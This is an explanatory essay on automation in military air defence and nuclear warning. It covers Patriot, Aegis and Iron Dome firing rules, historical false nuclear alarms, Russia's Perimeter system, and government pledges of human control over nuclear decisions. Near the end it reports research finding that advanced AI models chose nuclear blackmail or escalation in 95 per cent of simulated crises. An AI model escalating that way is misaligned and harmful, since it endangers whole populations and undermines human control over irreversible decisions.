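Ballistic missiles are easier to identify than aircraft because their flight path is distinctive, and the Army generally treats them and large rockets as hostile. Friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft, so crews need hostile criteria, the conditions under which they may declare an aircraft hostile. The Army's examples are starting to attack, appearing to be in position to attack, and not giving an appropriate friendly identification code.

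The last example greatly weakens the protection of weapons tight. A friendly aircraft may not answer because its equipment is broken or set to the wrong code. If silence alone counts as a hostile criterion, that aircraft is almost as exposed under weapons tight as it would be under weapons free. Anyone reviewing the rules therefore has to read the hostile criteria together with the weapons control status.

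Time pressure can have the same effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training manual which warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty. If a contact did not answer, crews were to send as many aircraft as possible to look at it. But if time was short, they had to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A missing reply is no stronger as evidence when there is less time to check it, so the manual was accepting a greater risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft to reduce the risk to the ship.

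### Permitted airspace, predicted impact and the launch envelope

Orders can open or close particular blocks of airspace to missile fire, and a rule can limit fire to certain hours. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires American weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

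The predicted impact is an area, and it is useful only for objects that cannot steer. Patriot crews see it as an ellipse on the screen, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Suppose the centre of the ellipse is 300 metres outside the straight edge of a large town, and the error at right angles to that edge has a standard deviation of 400 metres. The rocket then has a 23 per cent chance of hitting the town. If five more seconds of tracking halve the standard deviation without moving the centre, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Waiting can therefore save an interceptor, but only while one launched later could still reach the rocket in time.

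That limit comes from the launch envelope, the region of target positions and speeds in which the defender's interceptor has a useful chance of hitting. The envelope depends on where the defender's launcher is and how the target is moving. A launch zone, despite the similar name, is an area on the map from which staff expect the enemy to fire, and it stays the same until someone redraws it.

As a notional example, suppose an interceptor averages 700 metres a second and can hit targets between 3 and 20 kilometres from its launcher. A target at distance d flies straight towards the launcher at v metres a second. If the crew fires now, the two meet at a distance of

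700d / (700 + v)

If the target approaches at 300 metres a second, the crew can fire while it is between 28.6 and 4.3 kilometres away, a window of 81 seconds. If it approaches twice as fast, they have 53 seconds. If it flies away at 300 metres a second, v is negative, and an interceptor fired when the target is 15 kilometres away would have to travel 26 kilometres to catch it. That puts the target outside the envelope, although it would be inside if it were approaching from the same distance.

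Patriot's display can show the crew where an interceptor would meet the target if they launched it immediately. This helps them avoid wasting a missile, but it doesn't help them identify the target, because an airliner may also be well within the interceptor's reach.

### How four systems combine the conditions

Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy cruisers and destroyers, tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's own missiles towards them. Crews control its automation with if-then statements that the Navy calls doctrine. Kahn and colleagues describe several kinds. An IFF (identification friend or foe) doctrine sends a coded query to aircraft in a chosen area. An identification doctrine labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile from their location, speed, course and IFF reply. A drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look false, such as echoes from bad weather. Auto SM,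 named after the Standard Missile, picks out threatening targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. Auto-Special fires automatically at threats that meet set parameters, though a person can halt the engagement.

How much human judgment goes into an Aegis shot depends on which of these statements are active together. If Auto-Special is set to fire only at hostile tracks and sailors assign the labels, someone has judged each target before the system fires. But if an identification doctrine assigns the labels, a wrong one can lead to a launch before anyone has looked at the track. The drop-track doctrine poses the opposite danger because, like a censor zone, it could remove a real missile from the screen.

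According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), the ship's captain activates the rules. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour for the captain to choose from. The Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires ships' combat system manuals to cover how people enter rules that adjust the automated reactions. At sea, sailors can identify a track by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode, and several usually take part, which gives more than one person a chance to object.

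Patriot's crew has a simpler choice between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system ranks threatening targets but fires only if the operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator stops it. Identification has separate manual and automatic settings, so an operator in semi-automatic mode may be approving a shot based on a label the computer assigned.

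In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, considers Safeguard's high level of automation reasonable for its task. But Patriot works in lower airspace, where there are more kinds of objects and they are easier to mistake for one another. He also describes its automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement.

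When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed because of ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks intercepting them is too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

Bertuccelli's timings suggest that human approval is sometimes possible even against ballistic missiles. He allows 20 seconds for detecting the launch, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify the track, and 20 for selecting a launcher and loading the data, a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The Iraqi missiles he considers flew for three to seven minutes, although an interceptor can reach a ballistic missile only in the last part of its flight. The figures are rough and assume a single missile, an early warning and an attentive crew. Even so, they show that the need for automatic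 fire depends on when the warning comes and how many missiles arrive, not only on the type of target.

A tactical control officer at the console decides whether to engage and an assistant fires the missile, but their authority to do so comes from higher command. According to the U.S. Army, Patriot crews typically wait for an order by voice or data link before engaging aircraft, even though the system could fire without one. Hawley reports that after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The restrictions protected aircraft, but crews often had too little time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view they effectively removed Patriot from combat.

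Phalanx is a fast-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, which ships use as a last defence against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final two kilometres in less than 7 seconds, so in automatic mode the gun searches, tracks and fires by itself. It assesses a target mainly by its movement relative to the ship, without checking where it would hit the ground or whether it threatens a defended town. The ship's command decides when to put the gun in automatic mode. The crew can order it to hold fire, but they have so few seconds to do so that the decision to switch on automatic mode is the more important control.

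The land version defends bases against rockets, shells and mortar bombs as part of a system called C-RAM, which also takes data from counter-battery radars and can warn people on the ground. The U.S. Army accepts that these engagements cannot wait for approval from higher headquarters, so it delegates them to the lowest level that the rules of engagement allow. It relies on early warning and a working airspace plan to reduce the danger to friendly aircraft. The Army's manual does not describe the gun's firing modes, so it is unclear from the manual whether a soldier approves each burst or only supervises.

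Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011 to intercept rockets and shells, selects targets mainly by where they are predicted to land. Its radar tracks each rocket or shell, the control centre calculates the impact point, and the battery engages only those heading for protected areas. If 100 rockets arrive, 30 of them heading for towns, and the battery fires two interceptors at each rocket it engages, it needs 60 interceptors instead of 200. Soldiers run the control centre and can intervene, but Israel does not publish the crews' firing rules. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure who authorises automatic fire, or whether a soldier normally approves each launch or only has the chance to stop it.

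### What an order to stop does

Saying that an operator "can stop the system" may refer to any of several orders. The U.S. Army distinguishes them by what happens to missiles already in flight.

| Order | Effect on firing | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | An emergency order to stop firing | The crew must prevent them from hitting the target, if technically possible |
| Cease engagement (cease fire) | The unit stops firing at one target but may keep tracking it | They continue to the target |
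| Engage hold (Patriot and THAAD only) | The system does not automatically engage one target | They continue to the target |

The orders "cease engagement" and "engage hold" mainly prevent two interceptors from going after the same target. If a crew realises that it has fired at a friendly aircraft, only "hold fire" can still save the aircraft, because the other two orders leave the missile on its way. A gun crew can stop the next burst but has no way to stop shells already in the air.

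### One rule and three tracks

The following rule is invented. It governs a battery that defends a town against rockets.

"From 06:00 on Monday to 06:00 on Tuesday, the battery is in automatic mode and the weapons control status is tight. Launch an interceptor at any object that has followed the path of an unpowered rocket for at least 8 seconds, is east of the river, will land in the town or within 300 metres of it, and is still in the launch envelope. Treat every such rocket as hostile. In all other cases, do not launch, and show the track to the operator."

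Three objects appear east of the river: a rocket heading for the town, a rocket heading for an empty field, and an aircraft that does not answer IFF.

| Condition | Rocket to the town | Rocket to the field | Silent aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode is on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons tight permits the shot | Yes | Yes | No, because it is not identified as hostile |
| Follows the path of a rocket | Yes | Yes | No |
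| Is in the permitted airspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will land in or near the town | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Is in the launch envelope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The battery fires | The battery does not fire | The battery does not fire, and the operator sees the track |

Ignoring the second rocket is correct only if the field is empty. If displaced families have put up tents there since the staff last updated the map, the battery will let the rocket fall on them, even though every calculation was right.

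The aircraft's three apparent protections all come from its flight path. Under this rule, an object counts as hostile if it moves like a rocket, and the computer calculates an impact point only for objects it has classed as rockets. In 8 seconds, a falling object drops 314 metres below an aircraft that started at the same height and flew level, so an accurate track easily distinguishes the two. A bad track may not, for example if the software has joined echoes from two objects or the measured height is wrong by several hundred metres.

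Suppose such an error makes the computer treat the aircraft as a rocket. The aircraft is flying level at 3,000 metres and 150 metres a second. Without air resistance, a rocket at that height and speed would land about 25 seconds later, 3.7 kilometres further on, so the computer places the aircraft's "impact point" there. The point moves across the ground as the aircraft flies. If the town is two kilometres wide and the aircraft is heading for it, the point spends 17 seconds inside the town and its margins. This single error has removed all three protections. The battery fires as soon as the point crosses the boundary, so the operator doesn't have those 17 seconds to object, and once it has fired only a hold fire order can help.

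This version of the rule doesn't use IFF. Blocking fire at anything that gives a friendly IFF reply would protect many misclassified aircraft, because the reply is evidence from outside the radar track. This aircraft doesn't reply, so the block wouldn't protect it, though checking a flight plan or a camera might.

The staff can also remove the protection deliberately. If drones start attacking the town, the staff might add "any aircraft within 10 kilometres that does not answer IFF" to the list of targets. The impact condition cannot apply to aircraft, so only silence now distinguishes a target from an ordinary flight within that range. As in the Iraq calculation, most of the aircraft the rule selects will be harmless if real attacks are rare. Letting the operator decide about silent aircraft would avoid most shots at harmless ones, provided the operator had other evidence and enough time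 to use it.

### Judgment made in advance

Firing rules are a good example of building judgment into a system beforehand, which the US delegation to the UN expert group preferred to operator control. A ship's doctrine board can spend days on a question that an operator would have to settle in seconds. Its members can consult lawyers, test the rule in a simulator and argue with each other. The written rule also records what they decided, which makes it easier to hold them responsible.

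Hawley, who is critical of how the Army has used Patriot, accepts part of this case. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles calls for near-autonomous operation, since operators who trust the system too little can keep it from coping with the attack. But he does not think a person at the console is enough to ensure control, because in his experience an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

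The main objection is that the people who write a rule cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. Feldman and colleagues make this point about designers, and conclude that a system must be adaptable and let people see where its behaviour comes from. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

More thorough testing only partly addresses this. Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations, and staff could try them all in an afternoon. But a rule cannot respond to a fact that is not among its conditions. If the two sides sign a ceasefire, or a medical flight with a broken radio needs to land near the town, nothing in the example rule changes. The Department of Defense's requirement to stop or ask an operator helps when a system cannot keep within its limits, but not when an unforeseen situation meets every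 condition, because the computer detects nothing abnormal.

Handing the unusual cases to people does not fully solve the problem either. Hawley reports that operational tests of Patriot software after 2003 still produced incidents like those of that year, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for. He argues that crews who have only practised fixed drills are brittle in the same way as the software. A fair comparison therefore sets the rule against the crew that will actually be on duty.

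How much a crew can correct later depends on the design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The argument fits Patriot, whose operators have few chances to intervene. It fits Aegis less well, since a ship's command can choose new rules for each mission. But even an Aegis crew can write rules only about things the system measures or someone can enter. An official reviewing a purchase can therefore ask for the list of conditions the software accepts, and check whether it includes flight plans, protected flights and an expiry time.

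The argument for advance judgment is much stronger for rockets than for aircraft. A rocket's path shows where it will land, and it has no pilot who could change its course. Whether an aircraft is a danger depends largely on what its pilot intends, which a radar cannot measure. In keeping with this difference, the Army identifies ballistic missiles by their trajectory but usually has Patriot crews wait for an order before firing at aircraft.

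For both kinds of target, the people writing a rule have fewer changes to foresee if it expires soon. The example rule lapses after 24 hours, so each morning someone has to decide whether to renew it. That person can check whether a ceasefire has begun, who is living in the field and which flights are due. If they renew it without checking, the rule still rests on the judgment made on Monday.

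## Automatic warnings, from shelter alarms to nuclear alerts

A siren can be triggered on far weaker evidence than an interceptor, because a false alarm usually means only a few minutes in a shelter. Armed forces have therefore automated warnings more readily than the firing of weapons. A warning of nuclear attack also begins with a sensor and a computer, but it goes to a leader who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch weapons that cannot be recalled.

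### Alarms on a military base

In June 2004 American commanders in Iraq urgently requested protection against rockets and mortar bombs. The warning part of C-RAM, a system that also includes the land version of the Phalanx gun, arrived in February 2005. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office for the 2006 fiscal year, calls sensing, warning and interception "very effective in reducing casualties", but gives no casualty figures. Seven bases had the warning equipment by then, but only one also had guns to shoot the rounds down, so any benefit at the other six came from the warnings.

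The Army later gave its brigades a portable version called RAM (rocket, artillery and mortar) Warn. Radars send their tracks by radio to an air defence computer at brigade headquarters, which calculates the impact point and sounds the alarm towers inside the impact zone. Ayyad (2015), in *Air Defense Airspace Soldiers prepare for the watch*, describes an exercise with simulated enemy fire in which the system had wireless loudspeaker towers outdoors and speakers indoors.

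An automatic alarm requires two sensors to detect the same round, which guards against false targets like those the Q-53 produces. The U.S. Army therefore tells staff to overlap the radars' coverage. A brigade has two large radars and four small ones, so pairing them all for warning covers at most three separate areas. Because the radars' main job is still counterfire, staff must tell the commander what counterfire coverage the brigade would lose by moving radars to protect a base.

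People can hear an outdoor alarm up to 500 metres away, and the Army wants the towers no more than 1,000 metres apart. A unit that placed them 1,000 metres apart on a square grid would leave 21 per cent of the ground out of earshot. Full coverage needs a spacing of about 700 metres. The manual does advise units to let the sound from neighbouring towers overlap, which requires a spacing below the 1,000-metre limit.

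### Choosing who hears the siren

A predicted impact point always has some error, so the alarm has to cover an area around it. Suppose the error is circular, with a standard deviation of 400 metres. The round lands within 980 metres of the predicted point in 95 per cent of cases. Adding 200 metres for flying fragments gives an area of 4.4 square kilometres, and in a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 22,000 people have to take shelter. If a few more seconds of tracking halve the error, the area shrinks to 1.5 square kilometres and the number of people to 7,500, but they have less time to reach cover.

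Israel's Home Front Command, the military body that protects civilians, divides the country into alert areas. When a projectile appears to be heading for one of them, every siren in that area sounds, according to Breaking Defense's *Smaller polygons and cell alerts* (2025). The areas were once so large that a single rocket could send a whole city to shelter. An official told Israel Hayom (2019) that the Command had recently issued 850 alerts in two days and that its 255 areas were too big. A new digital system let it switch on each siren separately, and the number of areas rose to 1,700, as JNS's *IDF's Home Front Command creates most precise alert yet* reports. Israel covers about 22,000 square kilometres, so the average size of an area fell from about 86 to 13 square kilometres.

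Smaller warning areas help only if the prediction is accurate enough to tell them apart. If the likely impact area overlaps five neighbourhoods, the sirens have to sound in all five. Drones are even harder to predict because the calculation assumes a predictable path, and drones can turn.

The Command also sends warnings to phones, including a broadcast that reaches every phone in an area and needs no app. It first used the broadcast during Iran's missile attack in October 2024. If sirens and phones each reach 80 per cent of people, together they reach 96 per cent, provided that people who miss one are no more likely to miss the other, but someone asleep with the phone switched off may well miss both.

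### What false alarms cost

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2022) say they warn only the people in danger so that civilians receive fewer alerts and can carry on with their lives. Fewer alerts may also keep people willing to respond. Suppose one system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives so many false alarms that only 60 per cent of people take cover. It would protect 59 per cent of the people under attack. A system that detects 90 per cent of attacks, but that people trust enough for 90 per cent of them to take cover, would protect 81 per cent.

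The best evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond comes from tornado warnings. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. People under regular rocket fire see more proof that the danger is real, so they may keep responding for longer. But a resident who hears a siren and then an explosion ten kilometres away may count that as a false alarm, even though the computer's warning was correct.

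### Whether anyone approves an Israeli siren

Accounts differ on how automatic Israel's warnings are. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who offer the Israeli system as a model for Golden Dome, write that a radar detection can trigger a warning in seconds with no person involved. Ynetnews' *That piercing phone alert?* describes the phone broadcast and the Home Front Command's app as largely automated, using detection parameters that staff program beforehand. But Liron Bar, who developed an independent alert app, told The Jerusalem Post that the Command checks repeatedly before each alert. Bar said it waits a few more seconds, for example, when a missile that first seems to be heading for Jerusalem may turn out to be falling in Jordan.

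These accounts may describe different weapons. People next to Gaza have about 15 seconds to reach shelter from a rocket, which leaves no time for an officer to review the warning. A ballistic missile from Iran flies for more than ten minutes. According to Bar, warnings sometimes used to go out eight minutes before impact. He says a warning sent two minutes before impact is much more precise about where the missile will land. Bar is not an official, and he does not say whether people or software do the checking.

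Waiting for a better prediction spares people unchecked alarms only if nobody else publishes the first one. Bar says that many city emergency rooms receive the Command's data directly and that people there pass it to Telegram channels, which announce launches well before the sirens. The channels' readers get the unchecked alarms anyway, sometimes with the wrong number of minutes to impact.

### Hawaii, January 2018

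On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift. The recorded message for the drill included the word "exercise", but also the statement that it was not a drill. One officer mistook the drill for a real attack, chose the live alert from a software menu and confirmed the choice when prompted.

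An automatic system that required a radar or satellite detection would not have sent this alert. A second person might also have stopped it, since others on duty understood that it was a drill. The agency afterwards required two people to send an alert. The software's question gave little protection because it went to the officer who had already made the mistake.

The agency knew within a few minutes that there was no missile, but its correction reached phones 38 minutes after the alert, partly because nobody had prepared one in advance. Anyone who automates an alarm should therefore prepare a cancellation message at the same time.

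### From satellite to president

If a missile flew towards the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engine within about a minute. Large ground radars would pick it up later, once it rose above their horizon. Staff at NORAD would compare the data and judge how confident they were that the attack was real. The Pentagon's command centre would then connect the president with military commanders and advisers. If the president ordered a launch, crews would check that the order was genuine and carry it out.

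A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 12. The other times in this table are round numbers for illustration. They are based on the assumptions that silo-based missiles need 5 minutes to launch after the president's order and must leave before the attack arrives.

| Minutes after launch | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
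|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar confirms it | 12 | 5 |
| NORAD completes its assessment | 14 | 7 |
| Last moment for the president's order | 25 | 7 |
| Time to reach, brief and decide | 11 minutes | None |

If NORAD finished its assessment at minute 3 without waiting for radar confirmation, the president would have 22 minutes to decide in the first case and 4 in the second. Waiting for the radar takes up half of that time in the first case and all of it in the second.

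These deadlines apply only to weapons that the attack might destroy, mainly missiles in silos. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, so a president prepared to lose the silo missiles is under little time pressure and can wait to see whether anything explodes. As with return fire against a howitzer, the case for speed depends on the intended action.

### When two sensors agree

The United States looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that use different physical principles. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so sunlight that causes a false alarm from an infrared camera should not also produce a radar echo.

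Suppose that in any week each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting an attack that is not happening. If the errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same week is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

One sensor alone would give a false warning about every two years, and the pair about every 190 years. But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared cause, such as a fault in a computer that processes both signals, that fault would occur in one week in 1,000 and make both sensors appear to report an attack. Including the weeks when both sensors give false alarms by coincidence, the chance of a false warning would be about 1 in 925 per week, or once every 18 years. If all the false alarms came from the shared fault, the chance would be 1 in 100 per week and the second sensor would add no protection.

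A second sensor also cannot protect against faults that arise after the two data streams are merged. Such faults caused the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none of them had detected a launch. It took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The false alarm occurred because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site.

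In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at bomber headquarters showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no attack, and judged the warning false within minutes. The alarm came back three days later while technicians were looking for the cause. NORAD's communications equipment constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and a faulty chip worth less than a dollar had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

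On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported, with the highest level of confidence, one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Ground radars could in principle give the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an independent check, but they could not yet have seen missiles that had just taken off. Specialists who checked the satellite's images could not see a launch. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. After about five minutes, by his own account, he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the warning.

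On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but its path resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. By most accounts, officers tracked the rocket for about eight minutes before they could see that it would not come down in Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

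### Judgement, selection and luck

All of these warnings were false, and people correctly rejected them. We cannot judge from these cases how well people would recognise a real attack. A crew that dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have the same perfect record, but it would also dismiss a real one.

Five correct decisions, counting both alarms of June 1980, are a small sample, statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent per alarm. There is also a severe selection effect, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study the others.

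Less famous alarms give a larger sample. A Senate inquiry by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that from January 1979 to June 1980, American duty officers conferred over routine sensor signals 3,703 times, or nearly seven times a day. They conferred another 147 times over signals that might have been a threat, and four more alarms reached senior officers. None led to a launch. If the 151 more serious alarms were comparable and independent, the failure rate would probably be below 2 per cent. But most were much easier to dismiss than the alarm Petrov faced.

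How people reached their answers is better evidence than how often they were right. In 1979 and 1980 they compared the screens with data from upstream of the fault. Software could make that comparison too, and NORAD later added error checks to its messages. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate because it drew on his knowledge of American strategy and of his own equipment's weaknesses. It was also a guess, since a surprise attack on Soviet command posts might have begun with a few missiles. In 1995 the officers mainly needed time, which an automatic response might not have given them.

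Luck played a part as well. Petrov had engineering training and later said that some of his colleagues might have reported the attack as real. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, so it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The Norwegian rocket flew when relations between Russia and the United States were fairly good. The same track might have looked more threatening in September 1983, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

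People also helped cause some of these alarms, by letting test data into a live system and by failing to pass on Norway's notice. The evidence supports giving people independent information and enough time to use it, but not the broader claim that a person at the console makes a warning system safe.

### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call "Dead Hand". According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would monitor Soviet territory for the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General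 Staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining nuclear missiles.

By this account, Perimeter was semi-automatic, and people made the final decision. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. However, the officers making the decision would have had little to base it on, since the system would have put them in charge because they could not reach anyone else. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret.

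Perimeter could in theory make a leader more cautious. A leader who expects retaliation even after their own death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The system also waits for explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a track on a screen. Its conditions are not fully independent, since an earthquake could both shake the ground and cut the communication links, but it would not produce a nuclear flash or radiation.

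In 2019 two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider its own automated system. They argued that stealthier cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They suggested that an AI system could carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected giving AI that role in nuclear command.

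Their proposal addresses a different problem from Perimeter's. A system that has to respond before the warheads arrive must rely on warning sensors, which produced the false alarms of 1979 to 1995. A system that waits for explosions avoids most of these errors, but it acts too late to save the silo missiles, and surviving submarines could retaliate without it.

The United States has used other ways to preserve its ability to order a launch after a first strike. Until 1991 it kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, much like Perimeter's, but people had to decide to use them. It has also long kept airborne command posts and a line of succession. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. One plausible reason is that the United States keeps more of its warheads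 on submarines that are hard to find.

An accidental launch risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 1 in 200 over 50 years. Engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure to show by testing alone that the annual risk was that low. Switching the system on only in a crisis shortens the exposure, but explosions, broken communications and mistaken reports are most likely then.

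According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, research from King's College London found that advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This is another good reason not to let such a model choose the response. The finding is less relevant to a system like Perimeter, which follows fixed conditions and does not reason about a crisis.

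### What governments have promised

Babel's *США закликають росію і Китай не давати штучному інтелекту контроль* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States, Britain and France had clearly committed to leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, and invited China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, calls China's public agreement a valuable first step.

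The sentence covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. A computer could detect the attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, and both governments could still say that a human had decided. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further, promising a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they do not use the same words for different amounts of automation. Jiang would also ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start such an attack. They published their proposals in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style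 safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met later that month. China's account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet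 Sputnik. His remark concerned AI in general and added nothing specific on nuclear weapons.

Russia could have joined the commitment at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported talks among Russia, China and the United States on human control of nuclear decisions. The three presidents then issued a statement, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), that does not mention AI or human control. It repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, point out that the statement sets no date for that dialogue and contains no arms-control commitments.

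Pravda.Ru reports that in December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems, without the support of any nuclear-armed state. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). By early December, 75 countries meeting under the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons had urged nuclear-armed states to keep full human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

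Even a clear promise would be hard to check, because satellites can't monitor software the way they can count missile silos. Some of the safeguards that Pravda.Ru describes are physical, including one-way data links from the analytical computers to the command centre, where a person has to receive the data, and launch controls that need two mechanical keys. Inspectors could examine these without reading secret code, but they would need access to the places where nuclear powers are least willing to admit them.

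## Accidents and missed attacks: which safeguard failed

Outsiders can rarely inspect a weapon's controls, but official accident inquiries sometimes publish detailed accounts of how the controls worked. A reviewer can ask the same five questions of each account: what was automatic, which condition was wrong, what the crew could see, how long they had, and what would have stopped the shot.

The best-documented cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

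### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado at about 5,500 metres, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of two returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, and it had just begun its descent. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

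The battery was there to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

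The computer made this classification from the object's flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, gave Boese a list of the weapons Iraq fired. It includes ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missile. Tighter criteria would therefore not have caused the defence to miss any anti-radiation missiles in this war, though planners could not have been sure of that beforehand.

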